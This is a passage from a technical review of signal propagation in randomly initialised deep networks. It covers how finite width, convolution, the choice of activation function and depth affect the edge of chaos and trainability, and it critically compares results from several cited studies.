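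At any fixed width, even a large one, the chaotic phase ends when σ_w is large enough. Most layers then have no neuron near zero, and λ turns negative again. At width 50, this happens only at weights far larger than anyone uses.

### How wide the border is at finite depth

The exponent λ is defined in the limit of infinite depth, where its sign separates the two phases exactly. In a network of finite depth, the random steps can sum to a positive number even if the drift is negative.

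The random walk of ln D gives the size of this effect. For tanh with a bias variance of 0.05, raising σ_w² by δ above the finite-width edge of chaos adds about 0.21δL to the average of ln D over L layers. Between networks, ln D has a standard deviation of √(3.99L/N). The two are equal at

δ = 9.4/√(NL).

The inputs move apart in about 84% of networks at this distance above the edge, and in about 16% at the same distance below it. The table compares this distance, the half-width of the band, with the shift of the edge, which is 7.9/N.

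| Width N | Depth L | Shift of the edge in σ_w² | Half-width of the band in σ_w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 96 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 1,024 | 96 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| 1,024 | 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.009 |

The first row is approximate because ln χ₁ is not linear over such a wide range. Adding layers narrows the band but does not move the edge. The shift is therefore larger than the variation between networks only when the depth exceeds about 1.4 times the width. In a shallower network, the random draw of the weights usually has a larger effect than the correction to σ_w².

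### Identical signals as an absorbing state

Tamai and colleagues compare the transition to one in a system that changes over time, with depth in place of time. Some such systems have an absorbing state, which they can enter but not leave, such as a population with no infections left. In a network, the absorbing state is two inputs producing identical signals in some layer. The signals then stay identical in every later layer, because both pass through the same weights and biases. The ordered phase corresponds to a system that always falls into its absorbing state, and the chaotic phase to one that stays active, with the two signals remaining different.

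In a tanh network with real-valued weights, two different inputs almost never produce exactly the same activations, because that requires an unusually degenerate weight matrix. On a computer, rounding can make the activations equal. In single precision, two numbers that differ by less than about 6 × 10⁻⁸ of their size usually round to the same value. At width 50 and σ_b² = 0.05, a typical pair of inputs on the mean-field edge of chaos gets that close after roughly 1,000 layers, and later layers cannot separate the pair once its activations are equal.

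Physicists classify such transitions by critical exponents, the powers that describe how a system behaves near its critical point. Systems with the same exponents form a universality class. Let ρ be the decorrelation 1 − C averaged over many networks. At infinite width, the compression law gives one exponent, since ρ falls as 1/ℓ at the critical point. Tamai and colleagues derived two more. Slightly inside the chaotic phase, the steady ρ is proportional to the distance of σ_w from its critical value, and the correlation depth diverges as the reciprocal of that distance. All three exponents match the simplest theory of absorbing transitions, in which every part of the system interacts with every other. The mean-field curves of several smooth activation functions also fell onto a single curve after the depth and the distance from the critical point were rescaled.

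### A scaling law in ℓ/N

To see what finite width does, Tamai and colleagues sent two orthogonal inputs through random tanh networks at the mean-field critical point σ_w² ≈ 1.95, σ_b² = 0.09. They used widths from 50 to 400 and averaged over 10,000 networks at each width. The curves for different widths coincided when they plotted Nρ against ℓ/N, which means that

ρ ≈ N⁻¹ f(ℓ/N)

with the same function f for all widths. The extra loss that they added to the compression law explains this scaling:

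dρ/dℓ = −(μ/N)ρ − κρ².

The argument for the new term is heuristic. The leading departure from Gaussian pre-activations is of order 1/N, and any correction must vanish at ρ = 0 because identical signals stay identical at every width. The simplest term that meets both conditions is proportional to ρ/N.

The equation becomes linear in u = 1/ρ, since du/dℓ = (μ/N)u + κ. Its solution is

1/ρ_ℓ = (1/ρ₀ + κN/μ) e^(μℓ/N) − κN/μ.

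If the inputs start far apart and the network is wide, 1/ρ₀ is much smaller than κN/μ. Dropping it leaves

Nρ_ℓ ≈ (μ/κ) / (e^(μℓ/N) − 1),

where the right-hand side depends on ℓ and N only through ℓ/N, as the scaling law requires. For ℓ much smaller than N/μ this is the mean-field result 1/(κℓ), and at greater depths ρ falls exponentially. Their μ of 0.66, fitted at width 400, puts the crossover at about 1.5N layers.

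From this, Tamai and colleagues derived the design rule that the infinite-width theory describes signal propagation reasonably well if N ≥ μL. A network of 100 layers needs about 66 neurons per layer to meet it. The rule is lenient, because at N = μL the solution gives only 1/(e − 1), or 58%, of the mean-field decorrelation. To come within 10% of mean-field theory, a network needs about five times as many neurons, or 330 per layer for 100 layers.

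The same fit at other points on the tanh line gives a μ that grows with the compression rate κ. A more nonlinear network compresses its inputs in fewer layers, but it needs more neurons for every layer to stay close to the infinite-width theory.

### What μ measures

The rate μ/N describes an average over networks, and a typical network loses the difference between two similar inputs much faster. At σ_b² = 0.09, interpolating Caesar's values along the critical line gives a drift coefficient a₁ of about −1.8, nearly three times μ in magnitude. With 66 neurons per layer and 100 layers, a typical pair of similar inputs keeps only e^(−1.8 × 100/66), or about 7%, of its squared distance. For a typical pair to keep at least 1/e of it, N would have to be at least 1.8L, or 180 neurons per layer for 100 layers. The typical decorrelation also falls faster than the average in Caesar's simulations of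 networks of width 16 and 64 with input pairs that start at a correlation of 0.5.

μ also differs from the rate for the average of a small distance. μ comes mostly from averaging the quadratic compression loss κε² over networks. The average of ε² is ρ² plus the variance of ε, so the average loss exceeds κρ² by κ Var(ε).

A rough calculation shows that this extra loss has the form of the μ term. The random walk adds b₁/N per layer to the relative variance of ε, while compression shrinks relative deviations by a fraction 1/ℓ in layer ℓ. Together they produce a relative variance of b₁ℓ/(3N) at depths well below N. Since ρ is then about 1/(κℓ), the extra loss is

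κ ρ² · b₁ℓ/(3N) = (b₁/3) ρ/N.

With b₁ of about 4.2, this contributes 1.4 to μ. The average small distance grows at a rate of a₁ + b₁/2, or roughly 0.3, which reduces the contribution to about 1.1. At depths well above N, the average depends on the few networks whose walk has not yet fallen. The probability of such a walk decreases as e^(−a₁²ℓ/(2b₁N)), a rate of about 0.4/N. The fitted 0.66 lies between the two limits, as expected when a single number is fitted to a rate that changes with depth.

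For ReLU, the gap between the average over networks and a typical network is wider. Tamai and colleagues averaged over 40,000 ReLU networks at each width and found the same kind of scaling. The kink in ReLU changes the power in the compression law, so the scaling becomes ρ ≈ N⁻² f(ℓ/N). Their fit gave μ ≈ 0.27, so the rule N ≥ μL would allow 100 layers with only 27 neurons each. Jakub and Nica's formula for the angle between two inputs gives a typical loss of 2/N per layer, more than seven times the fitted rate. At width 27, under He's rule, the squared signal in a typical network would also fall to about a ten-thousandth of its starting size over 100 layers. The correlation between two inputs does not reflect this drop, because it does not depend on the size of the signal.

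### Convolutional networks

In a fully connected layer, every neuron affects every neuron of the next layer. Image-recognition networks are typically built from convolutional layers, whose neurons are arranged by position, as in an image. Each position has several neurons, one for each channel, and each neuron receives input only from nearby positions in the previous layer. Because the connections are local, a difference between two inputs can persist in one region of a layer and die out in another.

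A convolutional network with infinitely many channels has the same critical line as a fully connected network. Tamai and colleagues add a diffusion term to the compression law for convolutional networks because, at the critical point, a difference between two inputs at a single position spreads over a distance that grows as √ℓ with depth ℓ. In the chaotic phase, the difference spreads at a constant speed.

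Simulations by Tamai and colleagues suggested that networks with few channels belong to a different universality class, directed percolation. The standard example is an infection on a line of sites, where each infected site may infect its neighbours at the next time step and may recover. Once no site is infected, the infection cannot return. At the critical point, the infected fraction falls only as t^(−0.16) in one dimension, where t is time, and as t^(−0.45) in two, compared with 1/t in mean-field theory. Tamai and colleagues ran a million simulations of one-dimensional tanh networks with 400 positions, 10 channels and filters 5 positions wide, and 4,000 simulations of two-dimensional networks with 5 channels. When they rescaled the results with the known exponents of directed percolation, the curves for different σ_w roughly coincided. The best match came at σ_w² of about 1.98 in one dimension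 and 1.97 in two, slightly above the mean-field value of 1.95.

The universality class affects how depth trades off against layer size. In a fully connected network, the control ratio is L/N, depth over width. For a critical convolutional network with n positions along each side, Tamai and colleagues suggest L/n^1.58 in one dimension and L/n^1.77 in two. Doubling n would then allow about three times the depth in one dimension, while doubling the width of a fully connected network allows twice the depth. They inferred the convolutional ratios from the exponents and did not test them separately.

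The evidence for directed percolation is weaker than the evidence for the ℓ/N law. Some rescaled curves tilt away from the common curve, most visibly in one dimension, and Tamai and colleagues attribute this to the near impossibility of perfect order. Their theoretical argument also assumes random noise proportional to √ρ, which is usual in systems made of discrete units such as infected individuals. But a convolutional layer acts linearly on a small difference between two inputs, so the noise in a small squared distance should be proportional to the squared distance itself. The evidence for the directed percolation class is therefore the simulated curves, and the class could change at depths where the differences have become very small.

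### A rough boundary

In *Revisiting Deep Information Propagation*, D'Inverno, Hu and colleagues (2025) mapped the border between order and chaos for networks with the activation function erf. They sent two random inputs through the networks and coloured each point of the (σ_w, σ_b) plane by the squared distance between the two signals, averaged over the last 20 of 1,000 layers. At width 1,000 the border was a smooth curve, nearly the same for fully connected and convolutional networks. At width 100 it was jagged, and more jagged detail appeared each time they zoomed in.

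D'Inverno and colleagues measured the border's roughness by estimating its box dimension, which describes how the number of squares of side s needed to cover the border grows as s shrinks. The number grows as 1/s for a smooth curve, which has dimension 1, and as 1/s² for a border that fills an area, which has dimension 2. They estimated dimensions of about 1.85 for fully connected networks, 1.8 for convolutional ones and 1.9 for a variant whose weight matrices combine Fourier transforms with random diagonal matrices. They concluded that the border is a fractal, a shape with structure at every scale.

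Several choices push these numbers up. The border depends on a threshold, the distance above which two signals count as different. D'Inverno and colleagues computed the dimension for a range of thresholds and reported the largest value, so 1.85 is closer to an upper limit than to an average. The estimates also varied with magnification, and the least magnified maps gave the lowest. D'Inverno and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the grid spacing, but the variation also means that the result depends on the scales they examined.

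Another question is whether each map shows one network or many. D'Inverno and colleagues do not state whether they kept the same random weights and biases across a map, rescaling them by σ_w and σ_b at each point, or drew new ones each time. Caesar describes the maps as made at a fixed seed, meaning that the same random numbers served every point. The two cases have different consequences:

- With new weights at every point, neighbouring points would be independent networks. The band around the edge would be a speckle of networks that keep the difference and networks that lose it. Speckle fills an area, so its dimension is close to 2, and the roughness would be sampling noise.
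- With fixed weights, the map belongs to a single network and a single pair of inputs. A small change in σ_w alters the signal in every layer, and on the chaotic side that change grows with depth, just as a difference between inputs does. The final distance can therefore vary irregularly between neighbouring points.

Even with fixed weights, the border is not a fractal in the strict sense. Because erf is smooth and the depth is finite, the final distance is a smooth function of σ_w and σ_b. Under enough magnification, its contours become ordinary curves of dimension 1. The dimensions near 1.85 apply only to the scales that the maps resolve.

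For a typical network, neither case removes the transition. Another seed or pair of inputs would produce a different jagged border, scattered around the same finite-width edge of chaos. For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, width 100 and depth 1,000, the band formula gives a scatter in σ_w² of about 0.03 on either side. The fine structure is no help in choosing an initialisation because it is specific to the seed.

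D'Inverno and colleagues made a similar map for gradients, with width 50 and depth 400. They backpropagated the gradients of two random linear losses through the same network and measured the squared distance between them at the first layer. The border in this map had a dimension of about 1.6. They write that no mean-field theory exists for this experiment, but backpropagation is linear in the gradient it starts from, so the difference between the two gradients is the gradient of the difference between the two losses. Its size therefore follows the same random walk as the size of any single gradient. The map shows where that gradient vanishes, and its border is jagged for the same reason as the border in the map of distances.

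### Avalanches

Researchers can also look for a critical point by measuring avalanches, which are bursts of activity whose sizes and durations follow power laws when a system is critical. Ghavasieh and colleagues used avalanches to tune σ_w² in tanh networks without biases. An avalanche's duration T is the number of layers for which a signal stays above its starting strength, and its size S is the excess strength summed over those layers. The team collected about four million avalanches at each width and drew new weights after every 5,000 inputs.

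Sizes and durations followed power-law distributions, over more than three powers of ten for size and more than two for duration. Extrapolated to infinite width, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. Ghavasieh and colleagues point out that these are close to the values of 1.33 and 1.50 found in experiments on Barkhausen noise. This noise is the crackle a magnet gives off as its magnetisation changes in small jumps.

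A random walk without drift has nearly the same exponents. The logarithm of the signal size is such a walk when σ_w² has its corrected value, and an avalanche is a stretch during which the walk stays above its starting point. The probability that a driftless walk has not returned after n steps falls as n^(−1/2), so the probability that an avalanche lasts exactly T layers falls as T^(−3/2). Over T layers the walk typically rises to a height of order √T, which gives a size S of order T × √T = T^(3/2). An avalanche larger than S must therefore last longer than about S^(2/3) layers, which has a probability proportional to S^(−1/3), so the probability of a particular size S falls as S^(−4/3).

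In *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, Ghavasieh (2025) derived the walk from the variance map. At finite width N, the map gains a random term with variance 2D₁q + 2D₂q², where q is the signal size and D₁ and D₂ are constants of order 1/N that depend on the activation function. For tanh, D₁ is zero because tanh² has no linear term at small inputs, and D₂ is σ_w⁴/N. The noise is therefore proportional to q, and near σ_w² = 1 the logarithm of q drifts by σ_w² − 1 − 1/N per layer. This drift vanishes at σ_w² ≈ 1 + 1/N, which is also the correction that preserves the typical norm of one small signal.

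If the D₁ term dominated instead, the theory would give exponents of 3/2 for size and 2 for duration, as in mean-field directed percolation. Ghavasieh confirmed both sets by simulating the recursion at N = 1,000 for 200 million steps, with two functions constructed for the purpose. However, the test of the second set does not describe a real network, because it uses φ² = x² + 0.001x − x⁴/2 + 10⁻²⁰. This function is negative for nearly all x between −0.001 and 0, and the square of a real activation function cannot be negative. For a real activation function, φ² can have a linear term only if it also has a constant term, φ(0)². In a wide network, this constant adds more signal per layer than the noise can remove, so the signal doesn't die out. The choice of activation function is therefore unlikely to move a wide, fully connected network into the directed-percolation class in this way.

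Residual networks, in which layers add their output to their input, may be different. Ghavasieh and colleagues measured avalanches in three such image-recognition networks before training and found that their average size grew roughly as T², as in mean-field directed percolation. The power laws were less clean than in the tanh networks, and signal strength varies so much between layers of the residual networks that each layer needed its own threshold for defining an avalanche.

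A power law is weak evidence of where the critical point lies, because a random walk with some drift also follows one for a while. At σ_w² = 1, the log signal in a network of width N drifts by −1/N per layer with a variance of 2/N. This drift multiplies the probability of a long avalanche of n layers by about e^(−n/(4N)), so the power law lasts for roughly 4N layers. At width 25 that is 100 layers, and the distribution visibly departs from a power law if σ_w² is left at 1. At width 1,000 it is 4,000 layers, more than the 3,000 layers of the simulated networks, so observing a power law there barely constrains the correction to σ_w².

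These avalanches also concern the size of one signal. That size has a sharp transition only without biases, because biases keep it above zero at every σ_w². Ghavasieh and colleagues calculated how strongly the steady signal strength responds to a change in σ_w². In mean-field theory, this response diverges at σ_w² = 1 without biases but has only a finite peak with them, and the peak flattens as the bias variance grows. The line of these peaks meets the edge of chaos only at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0).

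The distance D between two inputs has a transition with or without biases, and Caesar measured its avalanches along the finite-width edge of chaos. There, ln D follows a random walk without drift, so the exponents should again be 3/2 and 4/3. In 30,000 to 60,000 simulated walks of up to 4,000 layers, the probability that the distance was still above its starting value after n layers fell as n^(−1/2). This probability was 4 to 9% higher than for a walk with independent steps at width 256, and 19 to 43% higher at width 16, because successive steps are correlated through the signal size.

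## When is a network too shallow for the edge of chaos to matter?

The edge of chaos matters little when a network is much shallower than its correlation depth ξ_c, because a growth factor χ₁ close to 1 compounds over too few layers to have much effect. With three hidden layers, almost any ordinary weight variance σ_w² preserves most of the difference between two inputs, but with 100 layers σ_w² has to be within about 0.05 of its critical value to do so.

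### What a small error costs at each depth

In mean-field theory, L layers multiply a small squared distance by χ₁^L. The table gives this factor for χ₁ = 0.9 and 0.95, both slightly inside the ordered phase. The last column gives the range of σ_w² in which χ₁^L stays between 1/e and e, calculated by solving the mean-field equations for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05. At this σ_b², the critical σ_w² is 1.76, and χ₁ = 0.9 and 0.95 correspond to σ_w² of about 1.37 and 1.55.

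| Depth L | 0.9^L | 0.95^L | σ_w² that changes the squared distance by less than a factor e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| 30 | 0.042 | 0.21 | 1.62 to 1.93 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 1.71 to 1.81 |

In deep networks the tolerance is about 4.7/L on either side of the line, where L is the depth. The three-layer range includes both LeCun's rule, σ_w² = 1, and He's rule, σ_w² = 2, which lie on opposite sides of the line. PyTorch's default, σ_w² = 1/3, falls outside the range because three layers then reduce the squared distance between two inputs to 1/27 of its original value or less. But without biases, the signal shrinks by nearly the same factor, so the angle between the inputs hardly changes.

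Very shallow networks should also gain little from exact tuning when the control parameter is something other than σ_w². Lesser and Chowdhury (2026), in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks*, study networks in which each neuron is randomly assigned a tanh or Swish activation (Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU). The control parameter is the fraction of neurons with each activation. In their infinite-width theory, the signal fades with depth on one side of a critical fraction and grows on the other. In their training runs on image datasets, test performance peaked near that fraction. Close to it, the signal changes only slightly per layer, so small errors in the fraction should matter little in a very shallow network.

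### The first layers

χ₁ describes a layer whose signal has already settled at q*. The first hidden layer starts somewhere else. Its signal size is

q₁ = σ_w² m + σ_b²,

where m is the mean square of the input values. MNIST pixels scaled to lie between 0 and 1 have m = 0.112, while pixels standardised to zero mean and unit variance have m = 1. At the critical point σ_w² = 1.76, σ_b² = 0.05, the first choice gives q₁ = 0.25 and the second gives 1.81, and neither is close to q* = 0.57.

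The next layer multiplies a small squared distance by σ_w² P(q₁), instead of by χ₁ = σ_w² P(q*). This factor is 1.27 for the raw pixels, because small signals stay on the steep part of tanh, and 0.64 for the standardised pixels. Mean-field theory therefore predicts that, at the same weight and bias variances, the squared distance changes between the first and third hidden layers by a factor of about 1.5 for the raw pixels and 0.54 for the standardised ones. Lowering χ₁ from 1 to 0.95 would change it by only 10% over the same two steps. In a three-layer network, the scale of the input matters more than the exact position relative to the critical line.

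How long this lasts depends on the position along the line. The signal settles in roughly 1/(1 − F′) layers, where F′ is the slope of the variance map at q*. Caesar's values of F′ for tanh on the critical line give these settling times:

| Steady signal q* | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers to settle, 1/(1 − F′) | 26 | 11 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Near the linear end of the edge-of-chaos line, the signal in a ten-layer network never reaches its steady state. Further along the line, it settles quickly. In *Criticality versus uniformity in deep neural networks*, Bukva, de Gier and colleagues tracked the distribution of tanh outputs at σ_w² = 1.76, σ_b² = 0.05 from six starting values of q₁ between 0.1 and 3. They count networks of up to five layers as shallow because all six distributions reached the same shape within about five layers.

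They also trained very small networks on MNIST, with eight neurons in each of one or two hidden layers, and raised σ_w² as far as 100. With one hidden layer, χ₁ has no role at all, since the network contains no weights between hidden layers. Accuracy stayed near 93% up to a threshold in σ_w² and then fell roughly linearly. Bukva and colleagues had expected the threshold where the first layer's signal reaches 0.82, beyond which many neurons saturate, meaning that their outputs sit near ±1. For one hidden layer and m = 0.112, this gives

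σ_w² ≈ 7.3 − 8.9 σ_b².

(The paper prints a plus sign here, but the preceding equation gives a minus, and the measured threshold falls as σ_b² rises.) The measured threshold was about twice the predicted one. With two hidden layers, the predicted threshold was about 3.5 and the measured one was about four times that. These small networks thus trained well at weight variances several times the critical value, and saturation limited how large the variance could be.

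Choosing the variance of the first layer's weights separately can remove the transient. Caesar sets it to (q* − σ_b²)/d, where d is the number of input values and the inputs have unit variance, so that the first hidden layer already has the signal q*. Shrinking the inputs instead produces exactly the same signals before training, but the networks train differently. The size of a gradient step on a weight does not depend on the weight's size, so smaller weights change faster in relative terms. In a small test on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, 96-layer networks reached a validation accuracy of 0.846 with smaller first-layer weights and 0.825 with smaller inputs. At 32 layers, the difference was within the error.

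### The training test behind the depth rule

Schoenholz and colleagues provided the original evidence that ξ_c limits trainable depth. They trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with σ_w² from 1 to 4 and σ_b² = 0.05. They used stochastic gradient descent and RMSProp, which adapts the step size of each parameter. After 200 to 14,000 training steps, they plotted training accuracy against depth and σ_w² and overlaid curves at multiples of ξ_c.

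Networks trained when their depth was below about 6ξ_c. This limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, training time or optimiser, and networks closer to the critical line learned faster. At σ_b² = 0.05, the limit L = 6ξ_c is about 22 layers at σ_w² = 1, 100 layers at 1.52 and 300 layers at 1.67. The permitted range of σ_w² on the ordered side therefore narrows with depth, much as in the table above. It is wider than in the table because networks can still train with a loss larger than a factor of e.

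The factor of 6 came from the plot, and the theory does not explain why training should fail at that depth in particular. After 6ξ_c layers, the correlation between two inputs has covered all but e^(−6), or 0.25%, of its initial distance to its limit. Pretorius, Eloff and colleagues (2019), in *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?*, call the factor ad hoc and as yet unexplained.

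Schoenholz and colleagues also used dropout to test whether gradient size or ξ_c limits trainable depth. Near the critical point, dropout keeps the size of the gradients stable but makes ξ_c finite, so the two limits would fall at different depths. With 1% dropout, the deepest trainable networks had about 100 layers, and ξ_c predicted the trainable region for dropout of 1%, 2% and 6%. The loss of correlation between inputs therefore limited depth even where gradients neither vanished nor exploded.

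The test covers depth and weight variance but provides little evidence about width. The paper does not state the width of the trained networks, though its gradient measurements used a width of 300. Bukva and colleagues repeated the MNIST map with 784 neurons per layer and found the same pattern. Networks on the critical line learned efficiently up to about 270 layers. Even at that depth, the finite-width drift of −1.68/N per layer would leave a typical squared distance at 56% of its starting value, so a network this wide could not have revealed much of the finite-width effect.

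Pretorius and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 20 layers and 400 to 800 neurons per layer. They drew 1,120 designs at random, varying the dataset, optimiser, learning rate, batch size and dropout rate, and trained each design from the critical initialisation and from ten others. They chose the ten alternatives so that the signal would stay within the range of 32-bit numbers. In total they trained over 12,000 networks, each for 500 epochs (passes through the data). Training accuracy after 100 epochs and best test accuracy did not differ significantly over a wide range of initialisations around the critical point. Only very small or very large initial weights did worse.

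This is strong evidence that ReLU networks of moderate depth don't need precise tuning, but it only partly applies to tanh networks. Rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases doesn't change the correlation between inputs, so every initialisation in the trial lost information about how similar inputs are at the same rate. In a tanh network, changing σ_w² also changes that rate.

### Similar and unrelated inputs at three depths

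D'Inverno and colleagues compared what happens to two kinds of input pair in erf networks of 10, 100 and 1,000 layers. The first kind was two independent random inputs, and the second was an input and a slightly noisy copy of it, with a relative difference of 10⁻⁵. An ideal network would keep the first pair apart and the second pair close together.

At 10 layers, unrelated inputs mostly stayed far apart and similar inputs mostly stayed close together. As depth increased, the starting distance mattered less, until similar and unrelated pairs ended at the same distance, which was zero in the ordered phase and a fixed positive value in the chaotic phase. With σ_b = 1, the border between the phases lay near σ_w = 1.6, and solving χ₁ = 1 for erf gives 1.65.

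Depth matters because a small squared distance grows by a factor of about χ₁^L over L layers. A relative difference of 10⁻⁵ is a relative squared distance of 10⁻¹⁰, so to grow to full size it needs a χ₁ of about 10 in a 10-layer network, 1.26 in a 100-layer network and 1.02 in a 1,000-layer network. A 10-layer network can therefore be well inside the chaotic phase without amplifying small noise to a harmful level.

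D'Inverno and colleagues conclude that moderate depth and initialization near the edge of chaos best balance separating inputs with resisting noise. They trained no networks in this experiment, so their conclusion is based only on signal propagation, but it agrees with the training results for shallow ReLU networks.

### Where to sit on the critical line

Once a network is deep enough for the line to matter, one still has to choose a point on it, which sets the steady signal q*. A larger q* gives the network the nonlinearity it needs to represent nonlinear functions but also raises the compression rate κ. The table lists four points on the line. Its third column shows how much tanh reduces a pre-activation of typical size √q*, a rough measure of nonlinearity.

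| q* | σ_w², σ_b² | Reduction by tanh | κ | Depth at which κL = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.24, 0.002 | 4% | 0.022 | 90 |
| 0.31 | 1.47, 0.013 | 9% | 0.07 | 28 |
| 0.57 | 1.76, 0.05 | 15% | 0.16 | 12 |
| 0.76 | 1.95, 0.09 | 19% | 0.23 | 9 |

Caesar measured how much compression a network can afford. In each random tanh network, the measurement followed 128 pairs of inputs whose decorrelations ε₀ ranged from 0.001 to 1, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If the network preserved similarities perfectly, the output decorrelation ε_L of a pair would follow exactly from its ε₀. In a real network, the points (ln ε₀, ln ε_L) scatter around a curve. Caesar fitted a cubic polynomial f to the curve and calculated

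I = ½ log₂( 1 + Var f / Var(ln ε_L − f) ).

This is the capacity, in bits per pair, of a Gaussian-noise channel whose signal is the fitted curve and whose noise is the scatter. With I bits, one can distinguish roughly 2^I levels of similarity. Caesar treats I as a proxy because the real scatter may not be Gaussian. Polynomials of degree two to five gave the same result to within 0.02 bits.

Compression lowers *I* by flattening the curve, and finite-width noise lowers it by widening the scatter. At 40 layers, *I* stayed constant, at the value for a linear network of the same size, until q* reached somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, depending on the width. It fell as q* rose further.

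The fall in I began when the range of ln ε had shrunk by about one nat, a factor of e, between input and output. Under the compression law, ε falls by a factor of 1 + κL for a pair with ε₀ = 1 but barely changes for a pair with ε₀ = 0.001. The range therefore shrinks by about ln(1 + κL), which reaches one nat at κL = 1.7. The exact mean-field map compresses a little less, and Caesar puts the limit at κL ≈ 2. For a compression of exactly one nat, the map gives q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and 0.14 at 96. At large depth q* has to fall as L^(−1/2), because κ grows as q*² for small signals. For erf, the fall in I also began near one nat.

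### How much information width allows

Below this limit, the ratio N/L alone determined I. Caesar's fit is

I = ½ log₂(1 + 1.2 N/L).

| Depth L | Width N | N/L | I, measured for tanh | I from the fit | I for ReLU under He's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 6.4 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 512 | 51 | 2.93 | 2.98 | 2.35 |
| 40 | 64 | 1.6 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 256 | 6.4 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.87 |
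| 160 | 128 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 160 | 512 | 3.2 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.30 |

Networks with the same N/L carry nearly the same information, as the first and fourth rows show. The random walk of ln D explains both the form of the fit and the size of its constant. The values of ln ε₀ are spread evenly over ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so their variance is 4.0. On the relevant part of the line, the walk adds a variance of about 3.6L/N. Roughly 60% of this differs between pairs in the same network, and the rest shifts all pairs together. The signal-to-noise ratio should therefore lie between 1.1 N/L, if all the added variance counts as noise, and 1.8 N/L, if only the part that differs between pairs does. The fitted ratio, 1.2 N/L, is within this range. Testing a wider range of similarities would raise the constant.

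Tanh carried 1.3 to 4.6 times as many bits as ReLU, and the gap grew with depth. ReLU has a single critical point, so it can compress less only if the function itself changes. In leaky ReLU, for example, a larger slope for negative inputs brings the function closer to linear.

The information measurements were made on untrained networks. To test whether the limit also applies to training, Caesar trained tanh networks of five sizes on MNIST at compressions from 0.25 to 3.5 nats. Accuracy was best at 0.5 to 1 nat for every ratio N/L, but the accuracy lost at higher compression depended on the ratio. At 2.3 nats, accuracy was below its best by 0.009 for N/L = 4, 0.006 for N/L = 2, 0.058 for N/L = 1 and 0.077 for N/L = 2/3. The scan used only two random seeds per setting, so the small losses at large N/L are uncertain, but the large ones are clear. Compression does more harm in a network that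 is narrow for its depth, because noise more easily hides the remaining differences between pairs.

### Saturation

Bukva and colleagues approached the choice of q* from the outputs of single neurons. Tanh outputs cluster around zero if q* is very small, and at ±1, where gradients vanish, if it is large. Between the two, the outputs spread almost evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, which they expected to be the most expressive state. They measured the distance from an even spread by the relative entropy,

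S = ½ ln(8πq*) + π²/(24q*) − 2,

which is smallest at q* = π²/12 ≈ 0.82. The settings with this q* form a straight line, σ_b² = 0.822 − 0.359σ_w², which crosses the edge of chaos at σ_w² = 2.00, σ_b² = 0.104.

They then trained networks along the edge of chaos, with 100 layers of 784 neurons on MNIST and 100 layers of 1,024 neurons on greyscale CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy after 30 epochs was equally good along the lower part of the line and dropped sharply beyond some σ_w². For learning rates near 10⁻³, the drop came at about σ_w² = 2.5, near the crossing. With smaller learning rates, it came at weight variances up to ten times the crossing value. On CIFAR-10, the decline was gradual. The even spread is therefore a rough guide to where saturation begins to slow training.

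These results seem to conflict with a limit at κL = 2. At the crossing point κ is about 0.25, so 100 layers give κL ≈ 25 and a compression of more than three nats, yet Bukva and colleagues' networks still trained. In Caesar's scan, tanh networks 64 wide and 64 or more layers deep did badly at 3.5 nats. Width probably explains most of the difference, since N/L was 7.8 for Bukva and colleagues' networks and at most 1 for Caesar's. Training time may explain some of it, because Caesar's networks trained for two epochs and Bukva and colleagues' for 30. The one-nat limit marks where untrained networks start to lose information about similarity, and a wide network can lose some of that information and still learn MNIST.

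### Three tests for a given network

Depth has three separate scales to compare with, and a network can be shallow by one of them and deep by another.

- **Depth against ξ_c.** If L is below ξ_c, the distance to the critical line hardly matters. Above about 6ξ_c, training fails.
- **Depth against 1/κ.** If κL is below about 2, the network keeps its information about input similarity. Above that, a smaller q* helps, especially in narrow networks.
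- **Depth against N.** The typical squared distance falls by e^(−|a₁|L/N) on the mean-field line, where |a₁| is between 1 and 2 for tanh. If L is much smaller than N, the mean-field edge of chaos is accurate enough.

The table applies the tests to two tanh networks at σ_b² = 0.05. The first test assumes an initialisation somewhat off the edge-of-chaos line, with χ₁ = 0.9 and ξ_c = 9.5. The other two rows are for initialisations on the line.

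| Test | 3 layers of 16 neurons | 96 layers of 64 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| L/ξ_c at χ₁ = 0.9 | 0.3 | 10 |
| κL | 0.5 | 15 |
| Finite-width loss, 1.68 L/N | 0.3 | 2.5 |

The small network passes all three tests. It is narrow enough to move the edge of chaos a long way, by about 0.5 in σ_w² to first order, but the shift has little effect over only three layers. Ignoring it shrinks the squared distance between a typical pair of inputs by about a quarter. The random draw of the weights matters more, because the final squared distance in the middle half of such networks ranges from 0.4 to 1.3 times its starting value. The input scale can change the result by a similar amount and is easier to control.

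The deep network fails all three. Setting χ₁ = 0.9 would leave it untrainable, and even on the critical line, the common choice σ_b² = 0.05 compresses far too much. Moving down the line to q* = 0.14 fixes this, but finite width still reduces the typical squared distance to about 17% of its initial value over the 96 layers. Raising σ_w² to compensate while keeping q* at 0.14 would require a negative bias variance. The nearest allowed point has no biases and σ_w² = 1.31, and its compression of 1.2 nats is slightly over the limit. In any case, the fit gives at most 0.42 bits per pair at N/L = 2/3, too little to distinguish two levels of similarity reliably.

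With 128 neurons per layer, the conflict disappears. The point σ_w² = 1.256, σ_b² = 0.0008 lies on the finite-width edge of chaos with q* = 0.14, and the maximum information rises to 0.69 bits.

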